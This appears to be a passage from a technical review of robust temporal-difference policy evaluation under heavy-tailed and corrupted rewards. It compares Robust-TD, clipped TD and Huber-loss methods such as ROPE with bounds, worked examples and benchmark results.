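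| Distribution is normal | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The learner cannot tell from contaminated data which row applies. If rewards of 10 and −10 each appear in 1% of steps, it may assume that genuine rewards have light tails and discard all of these as false. But if the prizes are genuine, as in the sharper example above, its value estimate is off by 1.01.

### When ordinary TD(0) does as well

Ordinary TD(0) is optimal on the two problems used to prove the lower bound. The observed rewards average 0 in both, so TD(0) converges to 0, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error.

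In a one-state problem with mean reward R and mean false reward C, TD(0) has a long-run error of ε|C − R|/(1−γ). Setting this equal to ρ√ε/(1−γ) gives the size of attack at which a robust method can start to pay:

|C − R| ≈ ρ/√ε

This threshold is 10 standard deviations for ε = 0.01, 32 for ε = 0.001 and 100 for ε = 0.0001. Rarer faults must be larger before TD(0)'s error exceeds the floor for rewards of finite variance. At the threshold, fixed false rewards add only about ρ² to the variance of the observed rewards, so they do not cause the wide oscillations seen in larger attacks. The threshold is lower if the genuine rewards have light tails and the learner uses a method that exploits this. If the genuine rewards are normal and the learner uses the median, it is about 1.25 standard deviations.

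The false signals in Maity and Mitra's experiments were at least hundreds of times larger than this threshold, so the experiments do not show which method is better when faults are moderate.

Many sensors cannot produce arbitrarily large readings. Suppose that all readings, genuine or false, lie in a range of width W. TD(0) then has an error of at most εW/(1−γ), which is below ρ√ε/(1−γ) if W is less than ρ/√ε. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the limited range rules out the rare rewards used in its proof. Moving a small share of genuine rewards from one end of the range to the other gives a new lower bound of

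εW / (2(1−ε)(1−γ))

so in a one-state problem no method can reduce TD(0)'s worst-case error by much more than half. In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra themselves use a simple average for data with a known range, after clipping each observation to that range. If the sensor already enforces the range, clipping changes nothing, and TD(0) in effect computes the same average.

A robust method can even do worse than TD(0). In the machine example, suppose the meter can read only between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.005. False readings then move TD(0)'s estimates by at most 0.05. Robust-TD, with the same ε and its prescribed buckets, underestimates the value of a running machine by 0.21 even without an attack. If a faulty meter can read 10, however, constant false readings of 10 would raise TD(0)'s estimate for a running machine by about 0.46, slightly more than the limit of 0.43 for Robust-TD.

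## Discarding large updates: clipped TD for heavy-tailed rewards

Cayci and Eryilmaz designed their version of TD(0) for heavy-tailed rewards. The rewards are all genuine, but they need only have a finite moment of order 1 + p. The algorithm discards any update longer than a limit b_t, which grows over time. Cayci and Eryilmaz call it Robust TD learning, but this report calls it *clipped TD* to avoid confusion with Maity and Mitra's Robust-TD. The growing limit suits genuine rewards but eventually lets an adversary's rewards through, so a fixed limit resists an adversary better.

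### An example where TD(0) does badly

Cayci and Eryilmaz generated a random Markov chain with 64 states and set γ to 0.9. Each reward was the state's mean reward plus N − E[N], where N follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.4. This noise has infinite variance and satisfies the moment condition only for p below 0.4. The learner used four random features, averaged its iterates and projected θ onto a ball of radius 30 after each update.

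The mean squared error of TD(0) did not shrink, and at times grew, despite the projection, the averaging and a small step size. A noticeable fraction of the trials had extremely large errors. N exceeds 1,000 about once in 16,000 steps, and with a step size of 0.01, a reward of that size can move θ by up to 10, a third of the ball's radius. Clipped TD converged when run with the same states, rewards, step size and ball.

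### The algorithm

Let g_t again be the direction of the TD(0) update. Clipped TD does the following at each step:

1. If ‖g_t‖ is at most b_t, it moves θ_t to θ_t + α_t g_t. Otherwise it leaves θ_t unchanged.
2. It projects the result onto a ball of radius H around the origin.

After T steps, the algorithm returns the average of all the iterates.

Clipped TD discards any update longer than the limit and applies the rest in full, whereas "clipping" usually means shortening a long update to the limit. Discarding lowers the average reward more than shortening does, by 0.54 compared with 0.39 in a one-state problem with the Pareto noise above and a limit of 100. However, discarding removes a false reward of a million, while shortening still lets it move θ by 100 times the step size.

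### Why the limit has to grow

Suppose u is an upper bound on the expected value of ‖g_t‖^(1+p). An update g_t longer than b has length at most ‖g_t‖^(1+p)/b^p, so discarding such updates biases the average update by at most u/b^p. The remaining updates satisfy ‖g_t‖² ≤ b^(1−p)‖g_t‖^(1+p), so their mean squared length is at most ub^(1−p), even if the rewards have infinite variance.

In the one-state Pareto problem, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 reduces the bias from 0.54 to 0.09 but raises the mean squared length of the remaining noise from 27 to about 570. With γ = 0.9, those biases lower the value estimate by 5.4 and 0.9. Any fixed limit leaves some bias however long the run, so the limit has to grow to remove it. The step size can shrink to offset the extra noise.

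In the proof, the bias adds at most 4αHu/b^p to the expected squared error in one step, and the noise adds at most α²ub^(1−p). These bounds are equal when the limit b is 4H/α, so the limit should be inversely proportional to the step size α.

### Rates with and without full rank

For independent data, Cayci and Eryilmaz prove two bounds on the squared error in the values.

| | Step size | Limit b_t | Bound |
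|---|---|---|---|
| Any features | 2H/(uT)^(1/(1+p)) | (ut)^(1/(1+p)) | 6Hu^(1/(1+p)) / ((1−γ)T^(p/(1+p))) |
| Full rank (ω > 0) | 1/(ω(1−γ)t) | t | C/((1−p)T^p) if p < 1, C log(eT)/T if p = 1 |

Here C = (u/(1−γ)) (4H + 1/(ω(1−γ))). The paper's step size for arbitrary features has an extra factor of 1−γ, but the proof gives the constant 6 only without that factor.

Full rank means that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The bound for arbitrary features does not contain ω, so it is also useful when ω is positive but tiny. The settings for full rank depend on ω and H but not on p or u, so the user does not have to know how heavy the tails are.

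For p = 1, where the variance is finite, Cayci and Eryilmaz note that both rates match those of ordinary TD(0) with bounded rewards, which are about 1/T with full rank and 1/√T without it. The constant is larger because it contains the raw second moment instead of the variance. Heavier tails make learning much slower. With full rank, reducing the squared error by a factor of ten takes 10 times as much data if p = 1, about 320 times if p = 0.4 and 100,000 times if p = 0.2. Without full rank, the factors are 100, 3,200 and a million.

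The bounds are very large because u depends on the radius as well as the rewards. An update includes the difference between two value estimates, which can be as large as 2H, so u^(1/(1+p)) is at least 2H in the paper's formula. For H = 30, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.4, the bound for arbitrary features takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps to fall below 1.

The theorems assume *realizability*, meaning that some θ* in the ball reproduces the true value function exactly. Without it, Cayci and Eryilmaz add a term proportional to the smallest approximation error within the ball. A bound on only the distance to θ* requires θ* to lie in the ball but does not need realizability, because the average TD(0) update moves the parameters toward θ* with or without it.

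For a single trajectory, the paper proves only the slower rate, T^(−p/(1+p)). The bound has a constant of 7 instead of 6 and an additional term of order τH³/((1−γ)T^(1/(1+p))). For p < 1, this term shrinks faster than the main one, so the mixing time τ hardly matters in a long enough run. For p = 1, the two terms shrink at the same rate.

Another bound, for independent data and arbitrary features, holds with probability 1−δ. It has the same rate and grows only as a power of log(4/δ), but the user has to choose δ in advance because the step size and clipping limit depend on it. With p = 0.4, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bound by at most about a quarter.

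### The main experiments

The main experiments used 256 states, 128 features and Pareto noise with tail index 1.2 instead of 1.4, so p is below 0.2. They used the step size and the limit b_t = t for the full-rank case, and the radius was again 30. In one experiment, the transition probabilities were random. In the other, the states formed a circle, and the process stayed put with probability 1/3 or moved up to eight places in either direction. TD(0) often had extremely large errors in both experiments, while clipped TD consistently performed well.

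Both algorithms used the same states and rewards, so they differed only because of the few updates that clipped TD discarded. With this noise and limit, clipped TD discards an average of about 1.3 updates after step 1,000, no matter how long the run is.

The printed step size is hard to reconcile with these results. A standard formula for random matrices gives an ω of about 0.0007 for these features, which makes the step size about 15,000/t. An update just below the limit could then move θ by 15,000, although the ball containing θ has a radius of only 30, so the limit would make little difference. The simulations may have used smaller steps.

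### What discarding adds to projection

Projection keeps the squared error at or below 4H² after every update, which is enough to prove the same rates for TD(0) with projection and no discarding. (The calculations here are not in the paper.) An update is longer than H/α with probability at most u(α/H)^(1+p), and it then adds at most 4H² to the squared error. For shorter updates, the bounds above apply with b = H/α. Together, these errors add at most 9uH^(1−p)α^(1+p) per step. With the step sizes in the table, this again gives rates of T^(−p/(1+p)) for arbitrary features and T^(−p) for full-rank features.

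To gain from discarding under full rank, the user has to set a lower limit than b_t = t. Cayci and Eryilmaz multiply the bias by the diameter of the ball, but a bias of β moves the resting point by at most β/(ω(1−γ)), so it adds only β²/(ω²(1−γ)²) to the squared error. With a constant limit b = (uT)^(1/(1+p)) and a step size of order log T/(ω(1−γ)T), the squared error in θ is therefore of order

u^(2/(1+p)) log T / ( ω²(1−γ)² T^(2p/(1+p)) )

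For p = 0.4, the exponent of T rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 56 times as much data instead of 320 times. The user then has to know p, u and T.

The exponent 2p/(1+p) is the best possible. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* (Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Aggarwal, 2026) proves that no method can improve on it when minimising a function from heavy-tailed gradients. The lower bound comes from mean estimation, which is also a special case of policy evaluation.

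### Recent results without clipping or with dependent noise

Ordinary TD(0) does not always fail when the variance is infinite, and whether it does depends partly on how one measures its error. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) analyses a class of algorithms that includes linear ones, with neither clipping nor projection. In the notation used here, it proves that the expected value of ‖θ_T − θ*‖^(1+p) falls as T^(−p), which implies that the expected error falls as T^(−p/(1+p)). However, a single reward with infinite variance makes the mean *squared* error of such an algorithm infinite.

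Their theorem does not directly cover TD(0), because it requires noise that is independent across time steps and independent of θ. In TD(0), the random matrix A_t multiplies θ_t, and successive matrices on a single trajectory are dependent.

*Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia, 2026) does allow a finite-state Markov chain as well as unbounded additive noise, again without clipping or projection. However, its guarantee needs much lighter tails. For noise with Pareto tail index a, the bound on the squared error scales roughly as T^(4/a−1), so it goes to zero only if a is above 4. The requirement is stricter still if single updates can push θ away from the solution, as they often can in TD(0). In the earlier example with features 0.5 in state A and 1 in state B, a step from A to B does this because A_t = 0.9 ×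 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.2 is positive. The theorem doesn't cover rewards with infinite variance, for which a is at most 2.

Sarkar and colleagues handle infinite variance and Markovian data together by clipping in blocks. Their algorithm holds its parameters fixed during a block, clips each gradient, averages the results and makes one update. With high probability, the error in the function value is of order (t_mix/T)^(2p/(1+p)), ignoring logarithms, where t_mix is the mixing time. The mixing time matters more here than in clipped TD because extreme values can come from the chain itself and persist for several steps, whereas in Cayci and Eryilmaz's model the extreme part of each reward is new noise. The result applies to gradient descent on functions that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. The average TD(0) update is not generally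 a gradient, so TD(0) would need its own proof.

| Result | Applies to | Infinite variance | Markovian data | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayci and Eryilmaz | TD(0) | yes | yes, at the slower rate | yes | yes |
| Chandak and colleagues | stochastic approximation, including linear | yes | no | no | no |
| Agrawal and colleagues | stochastic approximation, including linear | no | yes | no | no |
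| Sarkar and colleagues | gradient descent | yes | yes | yes | no |

*Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise* (2024) also drops the assumption of bounded rewards, but in a different way. It gives finite-time bounds for TD(λ) in problems such as queues, which have infinitely many states and a cost that grows with the length of the queue. The algorithm estimates values relative to the long-run average reward, without discounting.

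For bounded rewards, *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* shows that ordinary TD(0) reaches a rate of about 1/√T on a single trajectory without projection. Lee and Orabona need neither projection nor ω, whereas clipped TD uses projection and requires ω for its faster rate. Clipping may not be worthwhile if rewards have more than two finite moments. *The Cost of an Unknown Horizon for the Last Iterate* (2026) cites a result by Suvorikova and colleagues that clipping need not improve the main error term of averaged stochastic gradient descent in that case.

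### Clipped TD under attack

Clipped TD with Cayci and Eryilmaz's growing limits does not resist an adversary, and they do not claim that it does. In the one-state example, where the true value is 10, TD(0) converges to 0 if 1% of the rewards are false rewards of −99. With b_t = t, clipped TD discards the false rewards for about the first 100 steps, but then accepts them and also converges to 0. Neither this attack nor the fixed limit discussed next is in their paper.

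The adversary can do more damage by making the false rewards grow with the limit. A false reward whose update is just below b_t moves θ by nearly α_t b_t. With the settings for full rank, this distance is always 1/(ω(1−γ)), or 10 in the one-state example. With the settings for arbitrary features, it is 2H(t/T)^(1/(1+p)), which reaches the full diameter of the ball at the end of the run. The extra factor of 1−γ in the printed step size would make these moves smaller, but they would still not shrink as the run gets longer.

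Suppose the ball has radius 30 in the one-state example and the adversary pushes the estimate upward. At step 10,000, each false reward raises it by nearly 10. The next one arrives about 100 steps later, and by then genuine rewards have removed only about 1% of the error. The estimate soon reaches 30, where only the projection stops it from rising further, and it usually stays within a few tenths of that value. Recovery becomes even slower as the step size shrinks. Averaging the iterates does not help, because nearly all of them are close to 30.

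### A fixed limit

If the limit stays at b, false rewards change the average update by at most about εb. Discarding genuine updates changes it by at most u/b^p, so the total bias is at most about

εb + u/b^p

There is also a term of at most εu^(1/(1+p)), for the genuine updates that the false ones replace, but it is no larger than εb if b is at least u^(1/(1+p)). A higher limit admits larger false rewards, while a lower one discards more genuine ones. The two main terms are equal at

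b = (u/ε)^(1/(1+p))

where the bias is 2u^(1/(1+p)) ε^(p/(1+p)). No other limit gives a smaller order in ε. For p = 1 the bias is 2√(uε). This has the same dependence on ε as the floor that no method can beat.

With ε = 0.01, u = 1 and p = 1, the best limit is 10. False rewards and discarding then each contribute at most 0.1 to the bias, for a total of at most 0.2. A limit of 1 or 100 would raise this bound to 1.01. In the one-state example, a bias of 0.2 moves the estimate by at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. If the genuine reward is always 1, the worst attack against a limit of 10 moves the estimate from 10 to about 11. False rewards of −99 have no effect.

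Cayci and Eryilmaz's limit for arbitrary features, (ut)^(1/(1+p)), reaches the best fixed value at step t = 1/ε, about when the first false reward is likely to occur. A user who knows ε can therefore let the limit grow until that step and then hold it constant. This algorithm needs no stored history, unlike Robust-TD, which uses its threshold only for the rare cases where its filter fails.

Like Robust-TD's threshold, a fixed limit must suit the scale of the rewards. If the machine's rewards are in cents, the estimates start at zero and the limit is 10, the algorithm discards the update from every running hour, and the estimates stay at zero forever. With a limit of b_t = t, the algorithm would start to accept these updates at step 100.

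For independent data, the bias bound leads almost directly to a guarantee. If β is the total bias, the expected squared error d_t obeys

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αω(1−γ)) d_t + αβ²/(ω(1−γ)) + α²(ub^(1−p) + εb²)

The last term becomes negligible as the step size shrinks, which leaves a squared error of at most β²/(ω²(1−γ)²). The argument requires that θ* lies in the ball, that u is valid for every θ in the ball, and that the probability of corruption is ε at each step regardless of the past, though the size of a false reward may depend on the past.

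A full proof for a single trajectory would also have to handle dependence between the states. The standard argument replaces θ_t with θ_{t−τ} and assumes that a small change in θ changes the update only slightly. Discarding violates this assumption, because a tiny change in θ can push an update over the limit. Cayci and Eryilmaz avoid the problem by applying the argument to the average update before discarding and bounding the effect of discarding separately. The same approach could work with false rewards, but someone would have to carry it out and determine how the error depends on the mixing time.

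The proof would also need a better value for u. If u has to hold throughout the ball, it is at least (2H)^(1+p). For p = 1, the bound on the squared error then contains εH². Since H must be at least ‖θ*‖, which can be of order 1/(1−γ), the bound can be worse than Robust-TD's by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², ignoring the number of features. Close to θ*, temporal differences are often much smaller than 2H. A proof that first showed θ reaches this region and stays there could use a smaller u, and therefore a lower limit.

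## Replacing the squared loss: policy evaluation with a Huber loss

Clipped TD applies an update in full or not at all, whereas a Huber loss limits an error's influence gradually as the error grows. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm on such a loss in *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike Robust-TD and clipped TD, the algorithm also produces confidence intervals for the estimated values. However, it converges to θ* only if the share of false rewards shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

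### The smoothed Huber loss

Let x be the temporal difference. TD(0) moves θ by an amount proportional to x, which is the derivative of the squared loss x²/2. Liu and colleagues replace this loss with

f_τ(x) = τ²(√(1 + (x/τ)²) − 1)

In this section τ is a threshold, not a mixing time. The derivative of the new loss is

g_τ(x) = x / √(1 + (x/τ)²)

g_τ(x) is almost equal to x when x is much smaller than τ, and it approaches τ without exceeding it as x grows. The table compares how strongly an error of 1 and an error of 1,000 affect the estimate.

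| Error | Squared loss | τ = 100 | τ = 10 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

With τ = 10, the larger error pulls about ten times as hard as the smaller one, not a thousand times.

The Huber loss moves the resting point of TD(0) from where the average of φ(s)x is zero to where the average of φ(s)g_τ(x) is zero. In the one-state example with 1% false rewards of −99, TD(0) converges to 0 instead of 10. With the Huber loss and a fixed threshold, the resting point is 9.90 for τ = 1, 9.00 for τ = 10 and 2.88 for τ = 100. With τ = 10, no false reward, however large, could push it below 8.99.

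### Two sources of bias

If the rewards of −99 in the same example are genuine, the true value is 0, and the resting point of 9.00 is too high by 9. Like median-of-means, a Huber loss gives too little weight to rare, large rewards that are genuine, unless similar rewards on the other side balance them.

This can happen even when rewards have no noise, because the loss acts on the whole temporal difference. The machine's rewards have no noise, but at the true values of 8.59 for running and 7.03 for jammed, an hour in which it keeps running gives a temporal difference of 0.14, and an hour that ends in a jam gives −1.27. With τ = 1, the loss treats jams partly as outliers, and the estimates are 9.09 for running and 7.44 for jammed. With τ = 10, they are 8.60 and 7.04.

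Features that cannot represent the value function are another source of bias. If the machine has a single feature, equal to 1 in both states, the learner has to give both states the same value. TD(0) settles at 8.33, between the two true values. With τ = 1, the Huber loss gives 8.68, which is above both. The temporal difference is always 0.13 when the machine runs and −0.87 when it is jammed, so the loss reduces the influence of the jammed state even though nothing about that state is random or false. (The calculations for these examples are not in the paper.)

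Both biases shrink roughly as 1/τ² if the temporal difference has a finite third moment. Adding 100 to every reward led Robust-TD to misrank the machine's two states. With one feature per state, the same change raises the Huber estimates by exactly 1,000, as it should, because the Huber loss acts on the temporal differences, which stay the same.

### The online algorithm

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues let the threshold grow with the number of observations, for example as τ_n = Cn^β, where the user chooses C and β. They call their algorithm ROPE (Robust Online Policy Evaluation). It works as follows:

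1. Start from an initial estimate θ̂₀ and the first n₀ observations. Use them to compute initial versions of the averages in step 3.
2. For each new observation n, set the threshold τ_n and compute the temporal difference x_n with the latest estimate, θ̂_{n−1}.
3. Update three running averages: θ̄_n, the average of all earlier estimates; G_n, the average of φ(s)g_τ(x); and Ĥ_n, the average of g′_τ(x) φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ.
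4. Set θ̂_n = θ̄_n + Ĥ_n⁻¹G_n.

Step 4 is a version of Newton's method, which uses a function's slope to estimate where the function is zero. The squared loss is a simple case that shows why this works. There g′ is 1, so Ĥ_n estimates −Ā, and G_n is approximately b̂ − Ĥ_nθ̄_n, where b̂ is the average of φ(s)r. Substituting this into step 4 leaves Ĥ_n⁻¹b̂, the sample version of θ* = −Ā⁻¹b̄. With the Huber loss, a large error has little effect on either average. For example, when τ = 10 and the error is 100, g is about 10 and g′ is about 0.001.

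ROPE has no step size to tune and does not require knowledge of ε, the mixing time, ω or the length of the run. Inverting the K × K matrix Ĥ_n from scratch takes on the order of K³ operations, but the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse after each observation in order K². Memory is also of order K², which is more than TD(0) needs but, unlike Robust-TD's, does not grow with the data.

### How many false rewards the theory allows

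Liu and colleagues assume a single trajectory in which the dependence between observations decays geometrically with the time between them. A share ε_n of the first n temporal differences may come from an arbitrary distribution, which can change over time and depend on past data. The other temporal differences, evaluated at θ*, need only a finite moment of order 1 + p for some p > 0, so their variance may be infinite.

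Their Theorem 1 also requires n₀ to be large and θ̂₀ to lie within a distance c₀ < 1 of θ*. With high probability, the error ‖θ̂_n − θ*‖ is then at most a constant times √K multiplied by

ε_nτ_n + τ_n^(−min(p,2)) + √((τ_n^(1−p) + log n)/n) + τ_n log²n / n

plus a term for the starting error. (The printed theorem has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.) The first term is the effect of false rewards, each of which pulls with a strength of at most τ_n. The next is the bias of the Huber loss, and the other two come from random variation. The starting error is roughly squared at every step, so 0.5 falls below one billionth in five steps. The constant hides the dependence on ω and 1−γ, which makes the bound hard to compare with Robust-TD's.

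The starting point must be within 1 of θ*. For the machine, θ* has length 11, so zero is too far away. To find a close enough starting point, Liu and colleagues suggest solving the Huber equation with a fixed threshold on an initial sample.

The theorem does not allow a constant share of false rewards if the threshold grows. For the error to vanish, ε_n must go to zero faster than 1/τ_n. With τ_n = Cn^β and a finite third moment, this means that the number of false rewards must be of smaller order than n^(1−β). To keep the error near 1/√n, the usual rate for clean data, β must be between 1/4 and 1/2 and the number must be of smaller order than n^(1/2−β). For a million observations, these powers of n are:

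| | β = 1/4 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to θ*: n^(1−β) | 31,600 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Error near 1/√n: n^(1/2−β) | 32 | 10 | 4 |

They indicate scale only, since the theory leaves out constants.

Under the constant ε that Maity and Mitra assume, Robust-TD's error stays near a floor, while the bound for ROPE grows with τ_n. In the one-state example, the threshold τ_n = 0.5n^(1/3) reaches 10 after 8,000 steps and 100 after 8 million. Between those two points, the resting point falls from 9.00 to 2.88, and it eventually approaches 0, the same wrong value that TD(0) gives.

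Holding the threshold τ constant would avoid this. The first two terms of the bound suggest a bias of order ετ + τ^(−min(p,2)). If only the variance is finite, the best threshold is of order 1/√ε and gives a bias of order √ε, the same as the error floor for that case. If the third moment is finite, a threshold of order ε^(−1/3) reduces the bias to order ε^(2/3). Liu and colleagues do not derive these results, and proving them would require checking that their argument still works when the error does not vanish.

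The theory is stronger for heavy-tailed rewards without an adversary. If p is at most 1, a threshold of order (n/log n)^(1/(1+p)) gives an error of order (log n/n)^(p/(1+p)). The squared error on a single trajectory therefore decreases with the best possible exponent, 2p/(1+p). Cayci and Eryilmaz proved only half that exponent for clipped TD on a single trajectory. Setting this threshold requires knowing p, and Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from an initial sample.

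### Confidence intervals

If the temporal differences have six finite moments and τ_n grows faster than n^(1/4), the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples. The number of false rewards must again be of smaller order than √n/τ_n. For any fixed vector v, √n vᵀ(θ̂_n − θ*) then has a limiting normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

σ_v² = vᵀH⁻¹Σ(H⁻¹)ᵀv

Here H = −Ā, and Σ is the sum of E[φ(s₀)φ(s_k)ᵀx₀x_k] over all time lags k, positive and negative, with the temporal differences evaluated at θ*. The nonzero lags account for dependence between observations. The threshold does not appear in σ_v², so in the limit the Huber loss is as precise as the squared loss on clean data.

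ROPE already computes Ĥ_n⁻¹. It estimates Σ online from a number of lags that grows as log n, with g_τ(x) in place of x. A 95% confidence interval for vᵀθ* is then

vᵀθ̂_n ± 1.96 σ̂_v/√n

The formula printed in the paper omits the √n. Setting v = φ(s) gives an interval for φ(s)ᵀθ*, the approximate value of state s, so the interval doesn't account for the error between this approximation and the true value. β must also be below 1/2 for the estimate of Σ to converge.

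*Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) traces confidence intervals for ordinary TD from an online bootstrap for Markovian data to more recent confidence regions. The regions of Zeng and colleagues do not require estimating Σ or choosing how many lags to include. Unlike these intervals, ROPE's remain valid when a very few rewards are false. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) notes that this line of work assumes a fixed data-generating process. The intervals therefore do not apply to a learner that uses its estimates to change the policy and then collects new data.

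Liu and colleagues also show that on clean data the distribution of their estimate approaches its limit quickly, with a remainder of order K log n/n, compared with about n^(−2/3) for averaged stochastic gradient descent on independent data. But this result requires β to be at least 3/4, which is outside the range for the confidence intervals and allows no false rewards.

### Simulations and hospital data

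Liu and colleagues compared ROPE with Ramprasad and colleagues' online bootstrap for ordinary TD, which runs many perturbed copies of the algorithm to measure their spread. They used 95% intervals throughout.

The first simulation had 50 states, 5 actions and 10 random features, with no false rewards. The reward noise followed either a normal distribution or Student's t distribution with 2.25 degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but no third moment. The threshold was C(n/(log n)²)^β with C = 0.5 and β = 1/3. Under normal noise, ROPE and the bootstrap had similar coverage, and ROPE's intervals were somewhat narrower. Under the heavier-tailed noise, the bootstrap's intervals were much wider. ROPE's intervals performed well under this noise, although the theory requires six moments. ROPE also ran much faster than the bootstrap.

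The test with false rewards used FrozenLake, a game in which a character crosses an 8 × 8 grid and earns 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise 0. With probability 0, 1/n or 0.05/√n, a random number between 0 and 100 replaced the reward. ROPE had better coverage and narrower intervals than the bootstrap, and its advantage grew with the contamination. The highest rate produces only about 5 false rewards in a run of 10,000 observations and 50 in a run of a million. This is still more than the theory of the intervals permits with β = 1/3, since √n grows faster than n^(1/6). For this rate Liu and colleagues also lowered C from 0.5 to 0.1, which would be harder for a user who did not know the contamination rate. Genuine rewards in this game never exceed 1, so capping every reward at 1 would have been a simple alternative, but they did not test it.

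They also applied ROPE to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The data contained 278,598 observations from 20,943 episodes of adult sepsis, and they grouped the observations into 752 states. The discount factor was 0.99. Rewards during a stay depended on measurements such as heart rate, and a much larger reward at the end depended on whether the patient survived. ROPE's intervals were narrower than the bootstrap's and took less time to compute.

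Narrow intervals are weak evidence here because nobody knows the true values needed to check coverage. The large rewards are also genuine and record the outcome that matters most. With C = 0.5 and β = 1/3, the formula from the simulations gives a threshold of only about 6 even at the end of the data. ROPE's lower projected Bellman error, a squared measure that is zero at θ*, is better evidence in its favor.

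### Huber losses with neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning often uses Huber losses, but not always to protect against bad data. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses one to remove a bias caused by replaying some observations more often than others.

How well a Huber loss resists false rewards depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. ROPE applies it to each temporal difference, which limits the effect of a single false reward. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) applies it to the expected temporal difference in each state, which changes how the learner divides errors between states but does not filter noisy rewards. If the learner keeps a separate value for each state, false rewards that shift a state's average reward would shift its value as much as under the squared loss,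 because the two losses have the same solution.

Their loss can help when features force different states to share a value. In one such problem with two states, the solution that minimised the squared Bellman error was about twenty times worse than the one that minimised the Huber version. But Patterson and colleagues also prove that the Huber version has the same solution as ordinary TD if the Bellman error is first projected onto the same features as the values. In that case, the loss affects only how the algorithm reaches the solution. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, their algorithm scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.47 for the same algorithm with a squared loss and 0.36 for DQN, a standard method that clips temporal differences. None of these tests included corrupted rewards, and no single reward was above 1.

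Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from stored data, on corrupted data in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. Their method, Robust IQL, modifies an existing algorithm called IQL by applying a Huber loss to individual temporal differences, rescaling the observations and combining several value estimates conservatively. They corrupted 30% of the data in three simulated robot tasks and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The table shows the scores averaged over the three tasks.

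| Corrupted element | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, random | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Rewards, adversarial | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states, random | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Next states, adversarial | 9.3 | 54.0 |

The gain was much larger for corrupted next states than for corrupted rewards. Yang and colleagues found that false next states gave the learning targets heavy tails, while false rewards barely changed their distribution. The adversarial reward attack only reversed the sign of rewards, so the false rewards were no larger in magnitude than the true ones. When the researchers removed one component at a time under mixed corruption, removing the Huber loss hurt performance the most.

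Later tests were less favourable to Robust IQL. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained both algorithms on corrupted data, then continued training them online, again with corruption. With corrupted rewards, Robust IQL led by 66.1 to 58.1 after the offline stage, but plain IQL led by 77.5 to 69.8 after the online stage. Plain IQL's lead was due to one of the three tasks. The paper found that Robust IQL makes the value targets less heavy-tailed but the policy more heavy-tailed, which leads to poor exploration.

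Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested corrupted observations and mixtures of corrupted observations, actions and rewards. Robust IQL did no better than IQL when the corruption was random (34.0 against 34.5), but much better when it was adversarial (38.2 against 22.5). They used only three random seeds and did not test corrupted rewards separately. *ADG* (2025) repairs the stored data with a diffusion model before learning begins. In most cases, ordinary algorithms trained on the repaired data outperformed their robust variants.

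## Adversaries that choose which rewards to corrupt

Under strong contamination, the adversary rather than chance determines which rewards are corrupted. This makes little difference when estimating a single mean, because the error floor is of order √ε in both cases if the variance is finite. But policy evaluation estimates the rewards of many states from one stream of data, and a strong adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one state.

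### A state the adversary can take over

Suppose each state has its own feature, one state makes up 0.5% of visits, and ε is 1%. In 100,000 steps the chain visits this state about 500 times. Random corruption would affect about 5 of those rewards, but a strong adversary may falsify any 1,000 rewards it chooses, so it can replace all 500. The learner then never sees a genuine reward from the state, so no method can learn the state's value, no matter how long the run is.

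In general, a strong adversary can falsify up to a fraction ε/π(s) of the rewards in state s. Once that fraction reaches one half, only outside information helps, such as the range of genuine rewards or the fact that a few shared features express the true values exactly. In the latter case, genuine rewards from other states can be enough to determine θ.

Work on bandits, which are decision problems with actions but no changing state, classifies adversaries by when they choose the corruption. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls an adversary strong if it acts after seeing the chosen action and the genuine reward, and weak if it must fix the corruption for every action beforehand. In the example above, timing hardly matters, because an adversary that decides in advance to falsify every reward in the rare state does the same damage.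 But an adversary that sees the rewards first can select which ones to corrupt by size. If 1% of genuine rewards are large prizes, a strong adversary with ε = 1% can delete every prize, whereas if the rewards open to corruption were picked at random, only one prize in a hundred would be among them.

### Why rare states are costly even under random corruption

The floor on Robust-TD's squared error contains the factor 1/ω². When each state has its own feature, ω is the frequency of the rarest state. Maity and Mitra attribute the factor to the lack of data from that state, which should help the adversary. This explanation is only partly convincing under Huber contamination, because the share of false rewards is the same in every state.

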